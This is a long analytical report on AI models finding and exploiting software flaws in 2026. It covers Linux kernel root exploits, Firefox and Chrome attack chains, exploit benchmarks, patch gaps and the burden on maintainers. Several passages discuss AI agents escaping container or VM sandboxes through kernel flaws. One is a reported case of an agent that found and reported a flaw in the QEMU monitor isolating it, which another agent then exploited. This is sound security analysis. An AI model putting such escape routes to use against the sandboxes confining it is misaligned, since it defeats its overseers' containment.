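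Some of that increase may reflect fewer refusals rather than greater ability. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model, and such models often refuse to write exploits. InternetUA reports that in a separate OpenAI test using flaws in three widely used server programs, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused every one. GPT-5.6 Cyber, the previous specialised model, is the fairer comparison. It scored 32.1 percent on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent, a large gain for one generation but much less than sixfold.

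### Duplicates, known flaws and unsearched code

Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes the flaws as unique. This matters because agents working in parallel often report the same mistake, so a total this large could otherwise include many repeats. The count still depends on what an auditor treats as a single flaw. If developers copied a faulty function into five drivers, an auditor could reasonably report one flaw or five.

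*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third of the flaws had already been discussed publicly. If that share applies to the 948, about 630 were previously unknown to the public. Some of the others may have appeared in Syzbot's published reports, many of which the kernel's developers leave open. Others may have had a proposed patch that had not yet reached the distribution OpenAI tested.

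Other searchers had already noticed some of the flaws, but slow repair left them exploitable on a current machine. An agent in a sandbox can use a known flaw just as well as an unknown one.

The overlap of a third is also high compared with the 5.7 percent a year in RAND's study. The two figures measure different things, but an overlap this large suggests that several searchers are now finding many of the same flaws in Linux. This helps defenders, because each flaw they fix is more likely to be one that an attacker also has.

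Where an exploit works matters as much as whether the flaw is new. Google runs a competition called kernelCTF, in which researchers attack a hardened kernel that exposes less of its code. OpenNET reports that 21 of OpenAI's exploits gave root access there and 25 leaked information. The 21 are about 2 percent of the 948, so an operator who had used similar settings would have blocked nearly all of them. But 21 is close to the 26 root exploits that human competitors had demonstrated in kernelCTF in all of 2026, and an agent needs only one working exploit to gain root access.

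The agents searched 7 percent of the kernel and found about one root exploit for every 3,000 lines they searched. That rate cannot reliably be extrapolated to all 40 million lines, which would give about 13,500 exploits, because the agents had chosen the code that looked most promising and much of the rest supports hardware that most machines do not have.

It is also unclear how much the agents missed within the 2.8 million lines. A second run would help. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same method works for two independent searches:

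estimated total = flaws in first search × flaws in second search ÷ flaws in both

If a second run also produced 948 exploitable flaws, and half of them had appeared in the first run, the estimated total would be 948 × 948 ÷ 474, or 1,896. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Since some are far harder to find than others, both runs would tend to find the same easy ones, and the true total would be higher than the estimate.

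### What the run adds to the famous cases

Schneier and Lie had complained that Anthropic showed only its best results. Much of this complaint does not apply to OpenAI's results for Linux, because the 948 flaws were not handpicked and the totals include the number of candidates, the share that agents could trigger and the full cost of the search.

More than half of the flaws that agents triggered in the run led to root access, which also weakens the reply that AI mostly finds flaws nobody can exploit. That proportion is high partly because the agents searched code that ordinary users can reach, so it would be lower for kernel bugs in general. But an AI agent in a container can attack much of the same code.

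These results undermine most of the earlier confidence that Linux could contain programs already running on it. In October 2026, a container on an ordinary distribution relied on a kernel with several hundred known or findable ways to gain root access. The container's own restrictions would have blocked some of them.

The same rate does not necessarily apply to other isolation layers. At one flaw per 3,000 lines, Firecracker's 50,000 lines would contain about 17 flaws that give an attacker control, but its design is good reason to expect fewer. The search of OpenBSD found nothing worse than a crash. Linux is the best-documented case of a poor result, and other programs need to be searched separately.

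OpenAI's run uncovered one flaw in a virtual machine monitor, although the agents were looking for kernel flaws. One agent's attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept ending in a crash. The agent traced the crashes to an error in QEMU, the monitor that isolated the test environment, and included the error in its report. Another agent then wrote an exploit for it, OpenNET reports. One flaw in software as old and large as QEMU is no surprise, but it is more worrying that the agent found it by accident from inside the virtual machine.

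### Firefox and other open-source software

GPT-6 Cyber also searched Firefox and found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as highly severe, according to Bot Mutiny. For each flaw, OpenAI supplied evidence and a test that reproduced it. Mozilla's rating makes this figure more useful than one based on the finder's own judgement, because a company that sells a security model gains from calling its discoveries severe.

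The earlier search by Claude Opus 4.6 probably missed most of these flaws. Some may be in code that Mozilla added later, but the browser changes little in a few months, so new code is unlikely to explain them all.

The model also showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than people had thought. Developers often rate a bug as minor because they think nobody could turn it into an attack, but whether anyone could depends on how skilled the available exploit writers are. More skilled ones can worsen a program's security record without finding new flaws, so maintainers cannot safely ignore a backlog of minor bugs.

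Searches of smaller projects have produced similar surprises, though the figures are less detailed. In the first week of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber on open-source software and found hundreds of bugs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 public reports across 19 projects, with many more findings still private. Maintainers still have to weed out plausible false reports, so "hundreds of bugs" is a much weaker result than 948 working exploits.

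Later, GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models helped develop exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library, InternetUA reports. Node.js, a common platform for running web servers, relies on Brotli, and the flaw could let an attacker run code remotely on affected machines. Each flaw counts equally in a total, although one in a shared library like Brotli can matter more than dozens in a program that few people use.

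### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

An old flaw is better evidence about a security record than a new one, because a flaw in last month's code has survived hardly any searching. Anthropic writes that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, but a total such as OpenAI's mixes old flaws with new ones. Three Linux flaws from spring 2026 drew enough attention that outsiders could see more of what went wrong.

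Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia each let an ordinary user gain root access. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) points out in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* that all three involve the page cache, the part of memory where the kernel keeps copies of files it has read. If a user can alter the cached copy of a file they are only allowed to read, other programs will use the altered version.

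AI's role is clearest in the discovery of Copy Fail, a Linux kernel bug. Xint Code, an AI code-auditing project, used a language model to examine the kernel for "about an hour", according to The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”*. The resulting exploit was short and worked reliably on many distributions.

No single programmer made the mistake. Voss traces it to three changes in the kernel's encryption code, each reasonable when its developer made it:

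- In 2011 one function began writing four temporary bytes into its output area. This was harmless, because the memory belonged to the program that had asked for the encryption.
- In 2015 the kernel began to accept pages directly from the page cache as input. This was also safe, because input and output stayed separate.
- In 2017 an optimisation made the function use the same memory for input and output, to save time. The four bytes could now land in the kernel's copy of somebody else's file.

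The flaw went unfixed for about nine years in widely used code. Like the OpenBSD flaw, it was hard to see because a reviewer had to connect parts that looked correct on their own. To catch it, the developer who checked the 2017 change would have had to remember a detail from six years earlier. Containers on the same host share the page cache, so this kind of flaw matters to anyone who relies on a container to confine an agent.

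Igor Seletskiy, head of the Linux company CloudLinux, told Vaughan-Nichols that one or two such flaws a year typically affect several distributions. In 2026 there were several within weeks. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, was calmer in the same article. He considered the recent flaws very minor and saw no real increase in the number of fixes. That was in May, and his own later figures make his claim about the number of fixes hard to defend.

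Fixes can also reveal flaws to attackers before most users have installed the updates, because anyone can read changes to the kernel's source code. The kernel's security team patched Copy Fail quietly, before distributions had heard about it on the mailing list where they coordinate updates. According to Techzine, the discoverer of Dirty Frag then had to publish early because somebody else had worked out the flaw from its quiet fix.

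### Why Linux's vulnerability count tripled

Security researchers refer to publicly known flaws by CVE numbers, from a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Since February 2024 the kernel's developers have assigned the numbers for kernel flaws themselves, under an unusually broad rule. They assign a number to any fix for a bug that might affect security, normally after the fix has reached a stable version, and they don't first establish that anyone could exploit the bug. They argue in their documentation that almost any kernel bug might affect security, and that they often cannot tell whether a bug does when they fix it.

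A kernel CVE thus records a fix. The CVE count includes many bugs that no attacker could use and omits unfixed flaws, even dangerous ones.

Kroah-Hartman presented a slide of the number of vulnerabilities per Linux release. It showed about 500 for version 6.9, little change for the next two years and then a jump to about 1,200 for version 7.0, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*. For version 7.2, the magazine and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* both give nearly 2,000, while TechSpot gives 1,500. Either figure is at least triple the count for version 6.9. The broad rule cannot explain the rise, because it was already in force when version 6.9 came out in May 2024.

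More searching is the obvious explanation. According to TechSpot, kernel maintainers said they received two or three security reports a week two years ago and five to ten a day in 2026, at least a tenfold increase. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private mailing list for these reports "almost entirely unmanageable". If reports grew at least tenfold and fixes only three- or fourfold, many reports must have been duplicates, mistaken or still waiting for attention.

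Most of the numbered flaws are minor or affect obsolete drivers. Maintainers have responded by deleting some of the old code, and dozens of flaws with it. The deleted code includes all support for ISDN, a digital telephone system from the 1980s. These deletions improve the kernel's security more than the flaws' low ratings would indicate, because nobody has to search or repair that code again.

OpenAI counted 948 working exploits on one distribution, while the kernel developers' count of nearly 2,000 includes fixes of every kind. It would therefore be wrong to add the two figures or to treat the first as a share of the second. OpenAI's figure is more informative for an operator.

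### Severity and exploitation in Google's figures

The increase reaches well beyond Linux. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, concluded that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover. The group's figures, which The Hacker News reproduces, allow a rough check on severity:

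| | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 5,045 | 10,740 |
| High-risk flaws | 131 | 350 |
| High-risk share | 2.6% | 3.3% |

The high-risk share rose slightly as the total doubled, which makes it difficult to dismiss the increase as noise. If AI had added only trivial flaws, the share would have fallen. But two months are too few to establish a trend in the share, and human researchers found many of these flaws, so the figures cannot show that AI's discoveries are more severe than theirs.

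Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws that searchers find. The Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 90 flaws disclosed in 2025 that attackers had exploited as zero-days, across all the software it follows. Attackers also exploit some flaws after the details become public. Of the three Linux flaws from the spring, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists only Copy Fail as actively exploited, although anyone could download exploit code for all three.

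These figures include only attacks that defenders noticed. They also reflect the goals of criminals and intelligence services, who usually want access to many machines or to a particular victim. These attackers can ignore a kernel flaw if a stolen password gets them in more easily. An AI agent trying to leave a sandbox has fewer alternatives, so it may use a flaw that no criminal has bothered to exploit.

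## Which defences still hold once a flaw is found

Developers of operating systems and browsers assume that every search will miss some flaws, so they add defences that limit what an attacker can do with one. These defences partly explain why old software has good security records. Some flaws did no harm for years because nobody found them, and others because nobody could turn them into a working attack or thought it worth the trouble.

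### Why one flaw is seldom enough

Suppose a flaw lets an attacker write to any address in the Linux kernel's memory. To gain root access, the attacker has to change specific data, such as the kernel's record of a user's rights. But Linux loads its kernel at a random location each time the machine starts, so the attacker doesn't know where that data is, and a wrong guess will often crash the machine. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker can get past this defence with a second flaw that allows reading kernel memory. The attacker uses it to find the data's address, then uses the first flaw to change the data.

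Several other common defences also force an attacker to find something more:

- **Memory permissions** stop the processor from running code in memory that a program can write to. An attacker who inserts new code cannot run it, and has to make do with the code that is already there.
- **Stack canaries** are secret values that a program keeps next to important data and checks before it relies on that data. An attacker who overwrites the data usually changes the canary too, and the program shuts down.
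- **Separate processes** confine a browser's most exposed code. A process with few rights displays the web page, and an attacker who takes it over needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

The defences that still hold once a flaw is found are hard barriers. They take away a capability, and the attacker usually has to find another flaw to get it back. Other defences add friction, which only makes an attack slower or more tedious. For example, an attacker without the source code has to work out what a program does from its compiled form, which takes skill and time but not another flaw.

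A defence that only slows attackers on one system can stop them on another. Suppose a program loads at one of 1,000 possible memory locations. If it restarts at the same location after every crash, an attacker who guesses once a second will find it in about eight minutes on average. If each wrong guess crashes the whole machine and the location then changes, guessing is a poor strategy, and somebody will probably notice the crashes.

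A barrier covers only the kinds of error its designers planned for. The Copy Fail flaw let a user alter the kernel's cached copy of a file without knowing any memory address, so randomising addresses did not stop it.

### Anthropic's claim about friction

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues warned that language models could weaken defences that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible". Models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly, so defences that rely mainly on friction may protect much less than they used to. The researchers expected hard barriers such as address randomisation and memory permissions to remain important.

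Some defences work partly by making attacks more expensive. Suppose a defence adds 200 hours of work for an expert who charges $100 an hour. That costs the attacker $20,000, and many attackers will look for an easier target. If a model can do the same work for $500, the defence will deter few of them. But an attacker who lacks a necessary flaw can't make up for it by working longer on the exploit.

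Anthropic's results support the claim about friction. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known Linux memory errors. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to gain root access with them succeeded. One exploit that combined several flaws took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The public flaws were easier targets than unknown ones, and in a few cases the model referred to published instructions for exploiting them. The two exploits described in detail also needed a permission that most hardened machines do not grant.

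Missing source code was not much of an obstacle either. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had worked backwards from 21 Windows kernel patches, without the source code, and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. It also built exploits for eight of 18 patches to Firefox, whose source code is public. The two sets of flaws are too different for a close comparison, but success rates of 38 percent for Windows and 44 percent for Firefox are not evidence that hiding the source code helped Windows much.

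In another example, the publicly known exploits for a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, worked only some of the time. The security researcher Seunghyun Lee had discussed a better approach with the person who wrote one of them, but they quickly dismissed it as too complex. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview used this approach to produce an exploit that worked almost every time. No one could have known from the flaw's earlier history whether such an exploit was impossible or just more work than people wanted to do.

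### Two Firefox exploits against 181

Within a few months, models also became much better at writing exploits. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the flaws that the model had found in Firefox and asked it for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more attempts. Tom's Hardware gives the success rate as 72.4 percent, which implies about 250 attempts.

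The target imitated the Firefox process that displays web pages, but without the process sandbox and some of the browser's other defences, so neither model had to break out of Firefox. According to Anthropic, those defences would have stopped Opus 4.6's two exploits. Many of the 181 successful attempts may have used the same flaw.

The comparison is therefore strong evidence that models improved at writing exploits, but it doesn't show how well Firefox's barriers hold. It also shows that calling a flaw unexploitable because a model failed to exploit it is risky. Opus 4.6 failed hundreds of times to exploit flaws that the next model could exploit.

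### Tests with the barriers in place

*ExploitBench* (2026), by Lee and David Brumley, tests models against the barriers themselves. It uses 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine and leaves all of the engine's normal defences on. These include the V8 sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects. An attacker who corrupts that memory still has to escape the sandbox to take over the rest of the process.

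Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards an attack inside the V8 sandbox. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview was the only one that escaped the sandbox reliably, in more than half of the 41 cases. Across all its attempts, it ran code of its choice in 21 cases. Only one other model did so, in two cases, and it needed its developer's own supporting software. The sandbox thus worked well against the other recent models but stopped the best one less than half the time. The tests used old versions of V8, so Mythos Preview may have benefited from sandbox weaknesses that Google has since fixed.

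*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of defences by switching them on and off. Each model had two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With the defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Standard defences, such as address randomisation and stack canaries, reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero.

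These scores may understate how often real attackers can get past barriers, because Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the model used the flaw they had given it. A real attacker who finds that route blocked can look for another. Even with the defences off, Mythos Preview reached the goal by another route in a further 69 cases.

Android restricts apps so tightly that many of the usual ways of exploiting the Linux kernel do not work there. *Aftershock* (2026) reports that AI agents still used memory errors to gain higher privileges with Android's production defences in place, and that some of their techniques appeared to be new. The defences included a system call filter, which many agent sandboxes also use.

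Sometimes an expected defence is missing. Mythos Preview took over FreeBSD servers remotely through a 17-year-old flaw, the simple one that Fort's small models later recognised. Carlini and colleagues write that, from reading the code, they might have expected a stack canary to prevent this. But FreeBSD used a compiler setting that adds canaries only to functions with certain kinds of data, and the faulty function had another kind. FreeBSD also does not randomise its kernel's location in memory. The researchers discovered that these defences were missing only when the model tried to exploit the flaw.

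FreeBSD may not be an unusual case. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a search of 25 projects that found, among other problems, protections that were off without any warning. Operators who rely on a protection should therefore test it on the actual machine, preferably by trying to get past it.

### The April limit and the October exploits

As of April, after several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the remotely reachable flaws it had found in the Linux kernel. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layers of defence. A remote attacker can do much less than someone who can already run programs on the machine, and usually sees only the machine's replies.

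The negative result was useful, but it covered only one model. Carlini and colleagues reported the number of scans but not of serious exploit attempts, so it is hard to tell how close the model came to succeeding.

Six months later, a newer model succeeded. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes five attacks that an unreleased research model had built, including one that took over a Linux machine remotely. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists what each attack achieved and what it required:

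| Target | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | The user visits a malicious page |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the user is signed in | The user visits a malicious page |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone and a USB connection |
| Windows | Crashes a server and can keep it down | The server answers requests in HTTP/3, a recent web protocol |
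| Linux | Runs commands as root, without a login or any action by a user | The server accepts multipath TCP connections |

The April limit therefore no longer held, at least for some servers. The attack could work only against servers that accept Multipath TCP connections, which can use several network routes at once, such as wifi and mobile data. Linux's developers fixed the flaw on 15 October. One success doesn't mean that the newer model could exploit all the remote flaws that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit.

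The Chrome attack used four flaws to cross several barriers. The model corrupted memory in V8, then escaped the V8 sandbox and took over the process that displays the page. It used a third flaw to learn the memory layout of the more privileged browser process and a fourth to run code there. If Google had fixed any one of the four, the attack would have failed until the model found a replacement. Replacements may not have been scarce, though. Anthropic says it reported 62 serious Chrome flaws that Google had fixed by version 156, and 13 of them were sandbox escapes.

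An attack that requires several flaws can seem impractical and become practical soon afterwards. If a searcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each of four necessary flaws, and the chances are independent, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding all four. If its chance of finding each flaw rises to 50 percent, its chance of finding all four rises to 1 in 16, which is 625 times as high.

It is unclear how much of this work the model did alone. Anthropic says the attacks needed only initial prompting and "little human involvement", but The Hacker News points out that the company does not explain what people did at each step. The flaws are easier to verify, because Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes. In its notes for some of the Chrome fixes, Google credits an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude".

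For a company deciding whether Chrome is safe to use, it makes little difference whether a model built the attack alone or with an expert's help, because criminals can also pair models with experts. The difference matters much more for sandboxes, because a confined agent would normally have no expert to help it.

### Which parts of a record survive

Evidence that human attackers lacked the patience to exploit a flaw loses most of its value against AI. If nobody has exploited a known bug for ten years because it would take an expert several weeks, that record offers little reassurance about a model that can do the work overnight. The same applies to a bug that developers left unfixed because its only exploit was unreliable.

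Evidence about barriers lasts longer, but its value depends on how easily a searcher can find the further flaws needed to get past them. An attacker needs a way to learn addresses to defeat address randomisation in Linux, and the OpenAI search produced 291 exploits that leak information, alongside 948 root exploits. Not every leak reveals a useful address, but randomisation must protect Linux less than it would protect a kernel where leaks are rare. Evidence for the barriers between browser processes also weakened when one company reported 13 ways through them, although fixing those flaws restored some of the barriers' strength.

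The most dependable defence is to remove code or put it out of reach, because even a very capable attacker can't exploit a flaw in code it can't reach. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this "the one thing that reliably works" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). A server that did not accept multipath TCP was immune to the October attack on Linux. Exposing less code also helped Google's hardened kernel block all but a few of OpenAI's root exploits.

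## Whether finding and fixing flaws restores confidence

Few developers can remove or block enough code to be safe, so most have to find and fix the flaws in the code they keep. If an AI model as good as the attacker's searches a program first, and the developers fix everything it finds, the program has a new security record that is evidence of security against AI as well as human attackers. This is the most serious reply to the argument that AI has made older records obsolete. SQLite's developers did much the same with fuzzers.

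The reply holds only if searchers remove flaws faster than new code adds them, the fixes reach the machines people use, and the defenders' searcher is about as good as the attackers'.

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects the first two. Once the rates have settled,

flaws present = new flaws per year × (average years to find one + average years to fix it and install the fix)

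For a hypothetical program that gains 50 flaws a year, this gives:

| Average time to find a flaw | Average time to fix it and install the fix | Flaws present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 months | 513 |
| 1 year | 3 months | 63 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 17 |
| 1 month | 1 week | 5 |

Finding flaws in a month instead of ten years removes about 97 percent of them. After that, faster searching helps much less than faster repair. The formula covers only flaws that the searchers will eventually find, and the rest pile up until a better searcher comes along.

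### What later searches of the same software found

If a program is running out of flaws, later AI searches should find fewer of them. Several models have searched Firefox within a year. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the 112 confirmed reports that Carlini and colleagues mention. According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), Mythos Preview found 271 flaws, which Mozilla had fixed by the end of April, and GPT-6 Cyber has found 81 since then.

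The drop from 271 to 81 may mean that fewer flaws remain, but Mozilla rated the 81 as highly severe, while the 271 may include milder flaws, and the two searches may have differed greatly in effort. The earlier rise from 112 to 271 is another reason for caution, because a better model found more flaws even after developers had started fixing the first batch.

Counts of fixes can't settle the question either. Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026), and Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 (News Wire, *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes*, 2026). Mozilla used to group the memory errors that its own staff found under a single CVE number, but now publishes a separate notice for each (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). The lists of fixes could therefore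 be longer than a year ago even if Firefox is running out of flaws.

The best sign that Firefox is running out of exploitable flaws comes from the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Two days before the 2026 contest in Berlin, Mozilla fixed a flaw that GPT-5.5 had found. OpenAI says this prompted five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit. If the five entries depended on the same flaw, skilled people probably had few other flaws ready to use.

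OpenSSL is a less encouraging case. The systems in DARPA's 2025 final found no real flaws in it. In January 2026 its developers published 12 flaws, all found by AISLE's system, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, an article by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. A Claude model has found at least one more, in code that verifies digital signatures. Anthropic (2026) lists it as critical on its public dashboard of flaws found by its models.

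Searches of FreeBSD have also kept finding serious flaws. *An AI audit of FreeBSD*, by the security company Calif, describes 15 in the kernel. Three let an outsider run code, five let an ordinary user gain more rights, and one let a program escape from a virtual machine. By June, researchers at OpenAI had confirmed 34 flaws in a broader search, though some of these may be among Calif's 15. These totals do not indicate that few flaws remain.

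curl looks much closer. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five findings from Mythos Preview that had arrived as "confirmed". After hours of checking, only one was a vulnerability, and a minor one, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, recounts. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives figures for a later batch of 34 reports from Anthropic. Stenberg's team rejected 19, rated six as low in severity and had yet to judge nine. Cornelißen notes that these figures rest on a LinkedIn post by Stenberg.

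curl, like SQLite, is small and has attentive maintainers. Developers of operating systems and browsers add code all the time, and searching each change as it arrives is a promising way to stop new code from refilling the stock. OpenAI found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google fixed three of them within days of the change that introduced them.

### How many reported flaws developers have fixed

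In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched less than 1 percent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidates from all its models, and maintainers had released fixes for 629, or 1.7 percent. The share looks better if it includes only flaws that Anthropic has reported. A message in the mailing list archive of Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures from May:

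| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled in just over five months, but the number of reported flaws waiting for a fix tripled.

Most candidates never reached a maintainer. Anthropic hired six security firms to check them, and by November the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of those reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest duplicated earlier reports, but Anthropic says it is also holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Those flaws are still in the software, and at least one company knows how to find them.

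VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, puts the number of fixed flaws at only 217 and says it rose by just 15 between 8 September and 2 November. According to Cornelißen, the figures disagree because the 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number measures repair better, but both are small compared with the backlog.

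The ledger also marked more than 1,650 of its 7,349 entries, over a fifth, as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck criticizes Anthropic for this because it means other people often found the flaws first. For users it is partly good news, because a fix works whoever reported the flaw. Unless Anthropic's own agents produced most of the duplicates, independent searchers must be finding many of the same flaws, as they apparently are in Linux. In an earlier article, VulnCheck raised the possibility that attackers will also find some of these flaws while they are still in the queue.

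### The work left to maintainers

AI-written vulnerability reports have improved much since 2025. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, wrote in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that open-source projects receiving such reports in 2025 could expect most of them to be "slop". By mid-2026, each report was probably based on a real bug, though many still misstated its severity.

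Maintainers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first. According to an analysis that Cornelißen quotes, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3 percent in those categories. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model's ratings far more often in April. The contractors and maintainers may have judged different flaws, and maintainers also tend to know better which code an attacker can reach.

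Maintainers spend about as long checking reports when a program has few flaws left as when it has many, so a good security record doesn't spare them this work. curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after AI-generated reports swamped the project. In April HackerOne suspended new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in open-source software, for much the same reason. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. This saves the team from handling them in confidence, but it lets attackers read about a minor flaw before anyone has fixed it, and some exploits combine several minor flaws.

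The Firefox team now spends 27 percent of its engineering effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to 何. Mozilla can move paid engineers from other work, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and that serious bugs took about two weeks to fix on average.

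The way flaws are reported affects how readily maintainers fix them. Calif sends FreeBSD's maintainers only flaws it considers high or critical, keeps the reports short, and includes a working demonstration and usually a suggested patch. The two teams also set up a direct channel, and the maintainers have since fixed many of the flaws within days. According to Cornelißen's own small scanning project, which checks each finding before reporting it, developers have fixed the flaws in 80 percent of its 120 reports. Checking and reporting 38,000 candidate flaws this carefully is hard.

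Anthropic has tried to ease the bottleneck by skipping its own review for projects that agree. By November, 3,225 of its 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without a check by the outside firms. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a page about the service that sends such reports, acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For these projects the service saves time, but it moves the checking from paid reviewers to maintainers. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic also promises to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before sending a project large numbers of findings. That protects maintainers but leaves some known flaws open for longer.

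### When a published fix reveals the flaw

A published fix can reveal a flaw before users install the update, as happened with Dirty Frag. The delay between a fix's publication and its installation is called the patch gap. Businesses typically take 30 to 60 days to install updates, according to CERT-EU.

CERT-EU also cites a Google estimate that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days. On average, then, exploitation started before a patch existed. The figure covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few long-exploited zero-days could pull it down, so it doesn't describe the typical flaw. But it shows that quicker patching alone would come too late for many victims.

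In October the research group Epoch AI measured how well a model could exploit the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The fastest success took 12 hours. Preparing the tests cost much more, and the group spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total.

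The published fix did not give the model enough to get past Firefox's other defences, so its attacks on the most recent versions also used a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with stronger models since February, yet that flaw remained until Ament and colleagues reported it and Mozilla fixed it in version 159. The group spent about as much on similar attacks against Chrome. All of them failed, though they might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model.

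Mozilla has moved to weekly updates and keeps the tests that accompany a fix secret until the update ships, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw. It also plans to stagger its fixes so that unshipped fixes for the page process and its sandbox are never public at the same time. An attacker who needs a flaw in each would then have to find one of them without help from a public fix. Mozilla has given no date for this plan, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*.

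Antipov also reports that Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. Each fix removes a flaw for people who update promptly, but it also gives attackers a hint about how to target those who don't. Companies that run sandboxes for AI agents control their own machines, so they can update them quickly. They have good reason to, because an agent that can read a project's public code can also learn about a flaw from its fix.

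### Whether defenders can keep their lead

Like Carlini and colleagues, CERT-EU is optimistic about defence in the long run. It blames the large number of discoveries on decades of underinvestment in security, and calls every flaw found and fixed "a door permanently closed". But a later change to the code can bring a flaw back, which is one reason developers keep tests for old bugs.

The same article gives the main reason for doubt. Attackers need only one working exploit and face few consequences when other attempts fail, while defenders have to check every report and repair each real flaw correctly without breaking anything else. Cheaper searching lowers costs for both sides but does little to reduce the defenders' extra work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that mishandling the mass of new discoveries could lead to more outages, according to 何.

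Ajit Varma, who heads Firefox, is more optimistic. He thinks AI is arriving just in time for engineers to fix flaws before criminals use them. Aas wrote that he did not know which side would gain more. Ament and colleagues also decline to say how models like GLM 5.3 will affect the overall balance, despite their own results with Firefox.

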